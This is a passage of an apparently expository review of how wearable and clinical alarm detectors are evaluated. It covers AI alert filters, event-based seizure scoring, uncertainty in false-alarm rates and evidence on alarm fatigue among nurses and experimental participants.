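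Two 2026 proposals add software between an existing detector and the person who receives its alerts. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system for patients whom hospitals monitor at home. It sends each alert to one or more of six specialist agents, which check for things such as a loose probe, exercise or chronic lung disease. A final component resolves conflicts between their results and either suppresses the alert or passes it to staff. For example, an oxygen level of 86% is acceptable for a patient with documented chronic lung disease, but in other patients anything below 94% prompts a closer look.

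The filter suppressed 82 of 98 synthetic false alerts (83.7%). The test included no cases of deteriorating patients, so it couldn't measure how many true alerts the filter would suppress, and a program that discarded every alert would have scored 100%. The researchers also generated the cases from the same categories of false alert that the agents were designed to handle, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Although the design allows for language models, the specialist agents in this test followed fixed rules.

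The filter did worst when explanations conflicted. It wrongly passed on nine of the 30 cases that needed the final component to resolve a conflict, and all three that combined a probe problem with a medical condition. Misro and colleagues plan a test on 200 real cases.

*Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a system that questions the wearer before deciding whether to send an alert. A simple predictor watches for changes in heart rhythm and sleep that might precede a migraine. When it flags one, a language model words questions about symptoms, and the software uses each answer to update the odds of a migraine with a likelihood ratio, as in the formula for a flag. The system alerts the wearer if the probability rises above 70% and stops asking without sending an alert if it falls below 20%.

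In one case, the probability started at 45%. It fell to 29% when the wearer reported no visual disturbance, rose to 57% when she said light was bothering her, and reached 84% when she mentioned mild throbbing on one side of her head.

The evidence comes from one person over 60 days. The predictor flagged 47 possible migraines, of which 18 were real. Questioning cut the false alarms from 29 to two but missed two of the 18 migraines. A stricter predictor that required changes in both heart rhythm and sleep left four false alarms and missed six migraines, so the answers added information. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, it lists 16 alerts in total, but also 16 true alerts and two false ones.

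The wearer in that example received her alert only after she had told the software that her head hurt. The predictor alone would have warned her almost three hours earlier, though with much less certainty. The questions are also interruptions, and Hermes asked 141 of them, about five for every false alarm it removed.

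## How to measure alerts instead of segments

Segment scores leave out the effect of the notification rule. They also tend to be too high, because the test data are often easier to classify than data from ordinary wear.

### How segment scores become too good

Many test sets are balanced, meaning that half their segments contain the event. PPV on such a set reflects a base rate of 50%, which is far above the rate for almost any wearer. The set also contains very little signal without the event. If it has 1,000 segments of 30 seconds, the 500 without the event add up to about four hours. Even if a classifier flagged none of those 500, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 17 false labels a day.

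*From epilepsy seizure classification to detection* (2026) reports that researchers mostly test seizure models on classifying pre-cut segments, although clinicians mostly need them to detect seizures in continuous recordings. The models performed significantly differently on the two tasks.

Scores also rise when segments from one person appear in both the training data and the test data, a form of leakage. Suppose ten people with AF and ten without each contribute 1,000 segments, and a researcher splits the segments at random between training and test sets. A model that had only learned to recognise the 20 people's pulse shapes would label nearly every test segment correctly, but it would do no better than chance on a 21st person. Overlapping segments make the problem worse, because the training set can contain a near copy of a test segment.

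Aziz and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate participants before they cut the signal into segments, create artificial examples or choose features. They describe a study that kept participants apart and recognised Parkinson's disease from voice recordings with 83–87% accuracy, lower than many studies that split recordings at random.

A model built for one patient has to learn from that patient's own data. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a set of standards for testing seizure detectors, recommends training such a model only on recordings made before the test recordings, because a real device would receive them in that order.

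Clean or motionless recordings raise scores too. None of the seizure wristband's 357 false alarms occurred at rest, so a test restricted to resting patients would have found no false alarms. Ding and colleagues criticise the Apple, Fitbit and Huawei heart studies for taking readings only at rest. In *Detecting Tonic-Clonic Seizures in Multimodal Biosignal Data From Wearables*, the signal around all 21 seizures was free of major artefacts. The analysis covered only the ten participants who had tonic-clonic seizures, in which the whole body stiffens and then jerks. They had about 0.8 a day, far more than most people with epilepsy have at home, so a PPV from this group would be higher than in ordinary use.

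Finally, researchers can leave difficult data out of the count, such as recordings that the software could not read, or whole patients. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* reports a sensitivity of 90.5%, or 38 of 42 seizures. That count covers only 17 of the 36 patients who had seizures, because the other 19 did not meet the study's criterion for changes in heart activity during a seizure. The figure is fair for a device that doctors give only to patients who meet the criterion, as all those with tonic-clonic seizures did, but it is too high for people with epilepsy in general.

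*Reliable detection of generalized convulsive seizures using an off-the-shelf digital watch* describes a study design that avoids several of these problems. The researchers tested a Samsung watch algorithm on each patient with seizures after training it on the others, and measured false alarms in patients without seizures. They then tested the algorithm on new patients without changing it further.

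### One seizure detector in hospital and at home

*Prospective multicenter study of continuous tonic-clonic seizure monitoring on Apple Watch* (Shah, Gonzalez Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) also tested a frozen algorithm in two settings. The hospital group wore the watch in four epilepsy monitoring units, where video and EEG recordings confirmed each seizure. The home group was made up of 13 outpatients with epilepsy and eight people without it, and caregivers reported the seizures.

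| | Hospital | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 | 21 |
| Hours of wear | 4,279 | 6,735 |
| Tonic-clonic seizures | 19, in 15 people | 10, in 3 people |
| Seizures detected | 19 | 10 |
| False alarms per 24 hours | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| PPV | 68% | 22% |

The watch detected every recorded seizure in both settings, but its PPV fell by two-thirds at home. False alarms were more frequent there and seizures were rarer, and the published figures are enough to separate the two effects. When a detector catches every event:

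PPV = seizures per day / (seizures per day + false alarms per day)

Participants had 0.107 seizures a day in hospital and 0.036 at home. The PPV would have fallen from 68% to about 45% if only the false alarm rate had changed, and to about 42% if only the seizure rate had changed, so the two effects were about equally large. A developer could reduce the effect of the false alarm rate by improving the detector, but the effect of the lower seizure rate would remain. Hospitals admit people to these units to record their seizures, so seizures are bound to be more common there than in daily life.

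The home results are less certain than they look in the table. Shah and colleagues mention 31 false alarms at home, but their rate and PPV both fit 36 better. One person had eight of the false alarms. The 100% sensitivity is also weak evidence, because its 95% interval goes down to 66%. According to an earlier abstract of the study (Shah, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021), the home users could see the alerts and reported their own seizures, so the count would miss any seizure that neither the watch nor anyone at home noticed.

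HealthDay's *EpiWatch app has high sensitivity for detecting tonic-clonic seizures* (2026) describes a later, larger hospital study in which 242 people in six monitoring units wore the detector, now called EpiWatch. According to the American Academy of Neurology, it detected 46 of 47 tonic-clonic seizures and raised 56 false alarms in more than 16,000 hours, or about 0.08 a day. It missed the other seizure while a caregiver was restraining the patient's arm.

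Those counts give a PPV of 45%. However, *High accuracy for detecting tonic-clonic seizures (TCSs) using an Apple Watch* reports that 20 of the 56 false alarms were triggered by other kinds of seizure that involved movement, which a caregiver might well want to know about. If those alarms counted as true, the PPV would be 65%. A false alarm rate therefore depends on which events the researchers count as true, as well as on the detector.

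### Scoring a recording event by event

Event-based scoring counts detected, missed and falsely reported episodes, which is closer to what a patient or caregiver experiences than a count of correct segments. It needs rules for matching detections to events. SzCORE uses the following ones for seizures:

1. Merge detections that are less than 90 seconds apart.
2. Split any detection longer than five minutes into pieces of at most five minutes.
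3. Extend each real seizure by 30 seconds before its start and 60 seconds after its end.
4. Count a seizure as detected if any detection overlaps this extended period, however briefly. Count every detection that overlaps no seizure as a false positive.
5. Divide the false positives by the length of the recording to get a rate per day.

The third rule allows a tolerance because even experts find it hard to mark exactly where a seizure starts and ends. The limit is five minutes because seizures rarely last longer.

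The table applies these rules to an invented one-hour recording with three one-minute seizures. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Seizure | Detector's positive stretches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00–7:00 | 6:50–7:10 | Detected, with 10 seconds of overlap |
| 21:00–22:00 | 22:30–22:40 | Detected, because it falls within 60 seconds of the end |
| None | 30:00–30:10 and 31:00–31:10 | One false positive after merging |
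| None | 38:00–45:00 | Two false positives after splitting |
| 51:00–52:00 | None | Missed |

The detector caught two of three seizures, so its sensitivity is 67%. It also produced three false positives in an hour, which gives a PPV of 40% and a rate of 72 false positives a day. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, is 50%.

Scoring the same hour second by second gives very different results. The detector flagged only 10 of the 180 seizure seconds, a sensitivity of 6%, and 460 of the 470 seconds it flagged were false, so the PPV is 2%. Accuracy is still 82.5%. SzCORE recommends reporting sensitivity, PPV, F1 and false alarms per day with both kinds of scoring. It omits accuracy and specificity, partly because there is no clear way to count the "non-seizures" in a recording.

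### How lenient scoring can mislead

The overlap rule by itself is easy to exploit. A detector that alarmed continuously for the whole hour would produce one long detection touching all three seizures, so it would have perfect sensitivity and no false positives. The splitting rule divides that alarm into 12 five-minute detections, nine of them false, which lowers its PPV to 25% and its F1 score to 40%. That is only ten points below the real detector's F1 score, but seizures are unusually common in this example. At a more typical seizure rate, the F1 score of a constant alarm would be close to zero.

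Tolerance also makes chance detections more likely. If a detector flagged 100 random ten-second stretches a day, its flags would overlap about 8% of one-minute seizures without tolerance and about 17% with SzCORE's tolerance.

This leniency suits some purposes better than others. A detection 50 seconds after a seizure ends is still useful to a neurologist searching a long recording, but much less useful to a parent in the next room. Merging can also hide repeated alerts. Four false alarms spaced 80 seconds apart count as one false positive, even if the wearer's watch buzzed four times. Dan and colleagues call their settings somewhat arbitrary and expect some users to adapt them. For a wearable, it is sensible to merge detections only when the notification rule also merges them.

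*Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics for Automatic Seizure Detection* (Shah, Obeid and colleagues, 2020) measures how much the scoring method matters by scoring EEG-based detectors in several ways on the same recordings. The table shows the best entry in a 2020 competition and the organisers' own baseline system.

| Scoring method | Best entry: sensitivity | Best entry: false positives a day | Baseline: sensitivity | Baseline: false positives a day |
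|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 23% | 0.64 | 43% | 11.45 |
| Time-aligned | 11% | 0.99 | 36% | 17.23 |
| Segment by segment | 13% | 25.85 | 52% | 1,301 |

The baseline has 11 false positives a day when they are counted one way and 1,301 when they are counted another. A reader who found the two numbers in separate papers would probably conclude that one detector was a hundred times worse.

Time-aligned scoring, a compromise that Shah, Obeid and colleagues favour, weights every event equally regardless of length but gives a detector partial credit for the share of each event it covers. In the invented recording, the first seizure would count as one-sixth detected and the second as missed. This makes it harder to score well by overlapping an event only briefly. It is stricter than necessary for a device whose only task is to call someone, since an alarm in the first ten seconds of a seizure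 is useful even if the detector misses the rest.

### How 28 seizure detectors did on unseen patients

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that used SzCORE's event-based scoring. The algorithms analysed EEG from 19 scalp electrodes, so the results do not carry over directly to wrist devices, but the competition is a good test of how far to trust developers' own figures. Teams submitted finished programs, and the organisers ran 28 of them on private recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. The recordings lasted 4,360 hours and contained 398 seizures, which three specialists had marked.

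| Algorithm | Sensitivity | PPV | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 29% | 1.34 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| SeizFormer | 77% | 2% | 83 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 |

The winner had an F1 score of 32%. Nearly all the developers had reported much better scores on data they had chosen themselves. STORM's 290 false positives a day are about as many as a constant alarm would produce, since a day has 288 five-minute periods.

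A preprint from May 2025 gave higher figures for the competition. The difference probably comes from patients in whom an algorithm detected nothing. Their PPV is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, but the 2026 paper counts it as zero before averaging over patients. If the winner's rates applied to the recordings as a whole, it would have made about 147 true detections and 243 false ones, which is a PPV of 38% across all detections, compared with 29% when averaged over patients.

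Even 29% is optimistic for everyday use. The organisers included only patients who had at least one seizure in hospital, and these patients averaged about 2.2 a day. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the PPV would be about 4% for someone who has one seizure a week.

The averages also hide complete failures. In 15 of the 65 patients, the five best algorithms all had an F1 score of zero. One algorithm had the highest average F1 score and another ranked best from patient to patient, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

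For 91% of the false detections, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms agreed, which suggests that most false positives came from quirks of individual algorithms. Requiring several different algorithms to agree might therefore remove many of them, because successive gates work best when their errors are independent. This requirement would also miss some seizures that only a few algorithms found, particularly short ones. The seizures that most algorithms missed lasted a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that most algorithms caught.

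### Giving each alert a value

Event-based scoring still treats all false alerts as equally bad and all detections as equally good. Handler and colleagues propose replacing the counts with values, called utilities, chosen by the people who will work with the alerts.

In one worked example, hospital software predicts every ten seconds whether a patient's heart will stop within five minutes, and a positive prediction sounds a loud alarm. A committee assigns a benefit of 1 to the first correct alarm for an event. It assigns a harm of 1 to a false alarm, which brings a response team running, and a harm of 0.2 to each repeated correct alarm, which disrupts the response. It assigns no benefit or harm when no alarm sounds.

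The software makes eight predictions around two events. It gives two correct alarms for the first event, misses the second, and raises one false alarm.

| | Counting predictions | Using the committee's values |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 2 of 6, or 33% | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| PPV (precision) | 2 of 3, or 67% | 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 1), or 45% |

The ordinary sensitivity is too low because it counts a miss when the software doesn't repeat an alarm that staff had already heard. The ordinary PPV is too high because it counts each repeat of a correct alarm as another true positive. By the committee's values, the alarms did 1.2 units of harm for every unit of benefit, so they were not worth having.

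Handler and colleagues also describe two classifiers that each make ten predictions per event. One is right on five of the ten predictions for every event. The other is right on all ten for half of the events and wrong on all ten for the rest. Both have a sensitivity of 50% per prediction, but the first detects every event and the second misses half of them.

However, the result depends on the chosen values. If the committee had valued the harm of a false alarm at 0.1, the precision would have been 77%. A utility score is informative only if researchers publish the values and the raw counts with it.

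The organisers of the 2020 seizure competition made a similar choice. To rank entries, they subtracted 2.5 percentage points from an entry's sensitivity for each false alarm per day, because clinicians had insisted on few false alarms. Before a separate penalty for using many electrodes, the best entry scored 8.9 and the baseline −7.5, although the baseline detected three times as many seizures.

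### Comparing notification rules

A developer can compare notification rules by scoring them on the same recordings. Ding and colleagues suggest drawing a precision-recall curve for each way of combining segments, counting alerts instead of segments, and comparing the areas under the curves. Varying the segment threshold produces one curve for a rule such as "five of six" and another for "11 in a row".

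This is a clear improvement on comparing segment scores, but the area under the curve has the weaknesses McDermott and colleagues identified, and it includes many settings nobody would use. A curve from hospital patients also would not apply at home, where events are rarer. Plotting sensitivity against false alerts per day avoids that problem, and a developer can read off the sensitivity at the rate a wearer would tolerate.

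Such a curve can also show when a more sensitive setting stops being worthwhile. In the SzCORE competition, the S4Seizure team submitted the same algorithm with three thresholds.

| Setting | Sensitivity | PPV | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 25% | 2 |
| Middle | 49% | 19% | 7 |
| Loose | 56% | 14% | 13 |

At 2.2 seizures a day, moving from the strict to the middle setting adds about 12 false positives for each extra seizure caught, and moving from the middle to the loose setting adds about 39. These figures are rough because the published rates are rounded averages over patients. The PPV only fell from 19% to 14%, which barely reflects the roughly threefold rise in false positives per extra seizure caught.

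### Time to detection

Ding and colleagues point out that none of the large heart studies reported whether their devices detected AF early enough for prompt treatment. Delay matters even more for seizures. The Apple Watch detector took an average of 32 seconds in hospital and 37 seconds at home, although the 2021 abstract reverses the two figures. The convulsions in *Detecting Tonic-Clonic Seizures* lasted 64 seconds on average, so a caregiver would typically hear the alarm about halfway through.

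An average delay covers only the events the detector caught, so missing the difficult ones can shorten it. A more robust measure is the share of all events that trigger an alert within a set time. In the invented recording, the detector caught two of the three seizures, 50 and 90 seconds after they began. The average delay is 70 seconds, but only one of the three seizures triggered an alert within a minute.

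Ding and colleagues also want researchers to test how accurately a device estimates when an episode starts and ends. Doctors need both times to calculate AF burden, the proportion of time that a patient spends in AF. A device could detect every episode and still underestimate the burden if it always recorded the start too late.

### Performance when the signal is poor

To measure how well a model copes with a disturbed signal, Ding and colleagues propose an "Artifact Tolerance Index". Software first estimates what percentage of each segment consists of artefacts. The researcher then plots a performance measure, such as sensitivity, against that percentage, and summarises the curve in one of three ways:

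- the slope, meaning how quickly performance falls as artefacts increase
- the largest share of artefacts at which performance stays above a chosen minimum
- the area under the curve

Suppose sensitivity falls in a straight line from 95% in a clean signal to 65% when 60% of the signal is artefact. Sensitivity then drops by half a percentage point for each percentage point of artefact. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 80%, the signal can contain up to 30% artefact.

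The proposal needs to be more precise before it can be used to compare products. A large slope is bad and a large area is good, so a high index could be good or bad unless the method is stated. Ding and colleagues illustrate the curve but give no index for a real device. The index also depends on the software that identifies artefacts, which can mistake an irregular rhythm for noise, and it does not include how often each level of disturbance occurs. If a wearer's signal is 50% artefact for two hours a day, the researcher can calculate the false alert rate for those two hours by weighting the curve by the time spent at each level.

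### How much wear time a claim needs

A false alert rate based on a short test can be very uncertain, even if the test produced no false alerts at all. If false alerts occur at random at a rate of λ a day, the probability of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). That probability drops to 5% when λT is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if a test of T days produced no false alerts:

upper 95% limit = 3 / T false alerts per day

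Three days of wear without a false alert therefore rule out a rate above one a day. Ruling out more than one a month takes about 90 days, and more than one a year takes three years. If one of the fall detectors had raised no false alerts in its 40 hours of recordings, its true rate could still have been as high as 1.8 a day.

When a test does produce false alerts, the uncertainty in their rate depends on how many there are. The table shows the exact 95% limits for events that occur at random, as multiples of the observed rate.

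| False alerts observed | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 times | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 0.21 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.48 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.67 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 0.81 times | 1.2 times |

The loss-of-pulse detector made one unintended emergency call in 21.67 user-years, which is compatible with a true rate from one call per 4 user-years to one per 850. Among a million wearers, that would be about 1,200 to 257,000 unintended calls a year. If the true rate is near the observed one, estimating it to within about 20% would take 100 calls, or more than 2,000 user-years of data.

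These limits are too narrow when false alerts cluster in certain people. The home seizure study's results best fit a total of 36 false alarms. If those alarms were independent, the interval would be 0.09 to 0.18 a day. The published interval is wider, 0.08 to 0.24, which is unsurprising given that one of the 21 people had eight of the alarms.

A study therefore needs enough people as well as enough days. By the same reasoning, if none of n participants had a particular problem, the upper limit for the share of wearers who have it is about 3/n. If nobody in a trial of 20 people had frequent false alerts, up to about 14% of wearers could still have them (the exact limit for so small a group). Ruling out a share above 1% would take about 300 people, none of whom had the problem.

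The rule also applies to missed events. If a detector catches all n events in a test, its true miss rate could still be up to about 3/n. The Apple Watch caught all ten seizures at home, so its true miss rate could still be up to about 30%.

### What a study should report

- The number of false alerts, the days of wear and the number of wearers, with a 95% interval that allows for clustering within people.
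- The share of wearers who had no false alerts, and the rate among those who had the most.
- The share of all events that triggered an alert, including events that occurred while the signal was unusable, and the share that did so within a stated time.
- The PPV at the base rate expected among the people who will use the device.
- The share of wear time that the software could analyse, with separate results for rest, movement and sleep.
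- The complete notification rule and the scoring rules for overlap, tolerance, merging and splitting, all fixed before the test.
- How the researchers kept the people in the test data separate from those in the training data.

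## How people respond to frequent false alarms

An alert can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. When most earlier alerts were false, people act on fewer of the later ones, or act more slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In a 1984 book about the effect, Shlomo Breznitz argued that it happens because each false alarm makes the next warning less credible.

### Answering alarms about as often as they are true

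In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates heard cockpit alarms while working on a demanding manual task. A quarter, half or three-quarters of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The others answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that seems to describe the same students, reports that the urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

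Probability matching works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and someone responds to a random 25% of all alarms, they miss three-quarters of the real events and make the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real event.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of reliabilities in four experiments with 256 people. In a simulated chemical plant, participants did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected a container about every ten seconds, and they decided whether to send each container for rework. The system's sensitivity was always 80% and its false positive rate 40%. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%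 or 90% of the alarms were true.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Under the cost-benefit condition given earlier, with B equal to C, the best strategy was to answer every alarm with a PPV above 50% and none with a PPV below it.

| Share of alarms that were true | Right decisions with the best strategy | Right decisions with probability matching | Alarms answered by students who mixed responses |
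|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 84% |

The two middle columns are calculated, and the last one gives the measured averages. Each group's average response rate closely resembled probability matching, but individuals differed. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of all alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

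*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people reacted to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants in that study responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and slowly when only 25% were.

These habits affect how many events a detector helps with. If people choose which alarms to answer at random, the share of events that get a response is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of alarms answered. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, built a classifier to filter out false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. It let through 93 of 158 true alarms and 52 of 340 false ones, which raised the PPV from 32% to 64% but suppressed 41% of the true alarms. With this filter, nurses who answer every alarm would respond to 93 true alarms instead of 158. Nurses who answer a share of alarms equal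 to the PPV would respond to about 60 true alarms instead of 50.

### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 students could look up the true state of a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, checking was the most common response, and no student ignored nearly all the alarms. Students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were 90% true were right on only 87%, because they often acted without checking.

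Checking reduced the number of orders for chemicals that students completed, to about 61 in the three groups with the least reliable alarms, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Even when Manzey and colleagues lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, students checked nearly as often.

A heavier workload had more effect. Students given a third task ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90% of them. When 30% were true, most students still checked.

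Students also treated following a false alarm differently from ignoring a true one, although both errors lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were true, many acted without checking and accepted a 10% risk of error. When 10% were true, ignoring an alarm carried the same risk, but they preferred to check. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

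### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* distinguishes compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, in an experiment that appeared in a journal in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. Some students had no help, and others had a spoken alert of one of three kinds:

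- The perfect aid made no errors.
- The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, a PPV of 56%.
- The miss-prone aid caught eight failures and missed 32, with no false alarms.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. The group with the false-alarm-prone aid also detected failures more slowly and less accurately than students with no aid. The miss-prone aid did not slow responses to its alerts, and students using it responded in 0.37 seconds.

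More surprisingly, students seemed to rely less on the false-alarm-prone aid even when it was silent. During these periods, their joystick error was roughly double that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They could safely have ignored it until the aid gave an alert, because the aid never missed a failure and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system.

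Manzey and colleagues did not find this crossover. The students in their experiment almost always relied on silence when it was 98% reliable, even though 90% of the alarms in that group were false. However, they cite several other experiments that did find a crossover, including the one by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler. Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students per group, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

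### Discounting, desensitisation and overload

A slow response to an alarm can have several causes, each with its own remedy.

| Explanation | What slows the response | What should speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Rational discounting: people have learned that few alarms matter | A low PPV | A higher PPV, or an easier way to check |
| Desensitisation: people notice or react to the sound less after hearing it often | The number of alarms, true or false | Fewer alarms, or time away from them |
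| Overload: people have more to do than they have time for | The total amount of work, including true alarms | Fewer patients or tasks |

The term "alarm fatigue" has no agreed definition and covers all of these. It includes a nurse who leaves an alarm for ten minutes because the last 50 from that patient meant nothing, which may be a sensible decision, and a nurse who no longer notices the sound. Someone timing their responses would record the same delay for both.

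The laboratory experiments are mainly evidence of discounting, because response rates followed the PPV even though the alarm system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The experiments were short, so they offer much less evidence about how hearing alarms for 12 hours a day affects people.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports a total of 2,558,760 alarms, most of them text messages without sound. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

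Four nurse scientists then used all the recorded signals to judge 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms, and found that 88.8% were false. A later analysis of the same data, *Patient characteristics associated with false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care*, gives 89.5%. The 88.8% figure is often quoted beside the total of 2.5 million alarms, but the judged alarms were only 0.5% of that total, and nobody assessed the rest in the same way.

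Two patients accounted for 55% of the judged alarms. One of them, whose heartbeats produced a weak signal in several ECG leads, accounted for 45%. Even if all of these two patients' alarms were false, at least 77% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Many other alarms were correct but useless. Over six days, one patient with persistent AF set off 15,296 AF alarms and 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate. Staff presumably already knew about the AF, but nobody adjusted the alarm settings.

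Drew and colleagues counted the alarms staff were exposed to but did not time any responses, so their results do not show how staff reacted. General Electric, which made the monitors, funded the study but had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

### What "72–99% false" means

Papers on alarm fatigue often state that 72–99% of hospital alarms are false. Ramachandran gives this range first as the share of alarms that are "clinically irrelevant" and then as the false alarm rate, which is a different quantity. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* quotes 85–99% for alarms that are either false or clinically insignificant.

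Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, assessed whether alarms in a children's hospital were valid and whether they were actionable. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
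|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Not valid | 24% | 61% |
| Not actionable | 87% | 99% |

In intensive care, the share of false alarms is 24% or 87%, depending on how "false" is defined. On the ward, 87% of heart rate alarms were valid, but none were actionable.

Drew and colleagues' data contain a similar gap. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues) lists 3,861 alarms in those data for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Of these, 502 (13%) were true but only 12 (0.3%) were actionable, apparently because Drew and colleagues counted an episode as actionable only if it lasted at least 30 seconds, and excluded one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode.

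Sources also define "non-actionable" differently. For Bonafide and Paine, a non-actionable alarm can be false, but *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses the term only for alarms that are correct and need no response. Some figures fall far outside the commonly cited range. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false.

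Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed 24 observational studies and found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%, with up to 26% in adult intensive care and 20% to 36% on adult wards. Only four of the studies met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias. Most hospital alarms need no action, but the exact share depends on the ward, the type of alarm and the definition of "actionable".

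### How quickly nurses respond

Paine and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether nurses respond more slowly after more alarms. In one, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long a nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

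| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

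Responses in intensive care became slower throughout. On the ward, the median response time barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The highest category contains only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so its figures are rough.

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it also fits other explanations. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the severity of the child's illness. A nurse who has just checked a child who has had 80 meaningless alarms also has a good reason to give the 81st less weight. In the laboratory, students kept responding to unreliable alarms when checking was easy, but these nurses had to walk to the room to check, because the message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

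The other study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond for the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds for the rest. The number of false alarms made no measurable difference to response time, which suggests that a heavy workload explains the delay better than lost trust in the alarms does.

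A larger follow-up, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), examined more factors that might affect response time. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the team recorded 551 hours of care by 38 nurses on a children's ward. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. If every alarm had prompted a one-minute visit, nurses would have spent almost four hours for each actionable alarm.

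Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster to alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, and to alarms for children who had already had one that needed intervention. Discounting predicts this, because these alarms are more likely to matter or the stakes are higher. Nurses also responded faster when they had only one patient, which fits overload, and earlier in their shifts, which fits ordinary tiredness. Those with less than a year's experience were faster too, perhaps because they had not yet learned how rarely alarms matter.

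*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* compared nurses with and without a smartwatch that helped them triage alarms, and its results fit the laboratory findings on checking. The median response time to actionable alarms was 3.27 minutes with the watch and 8.12 minutes without it. Responses to non-actionable alarms were also faster with the watch.

### Deaths after unanswered alarms

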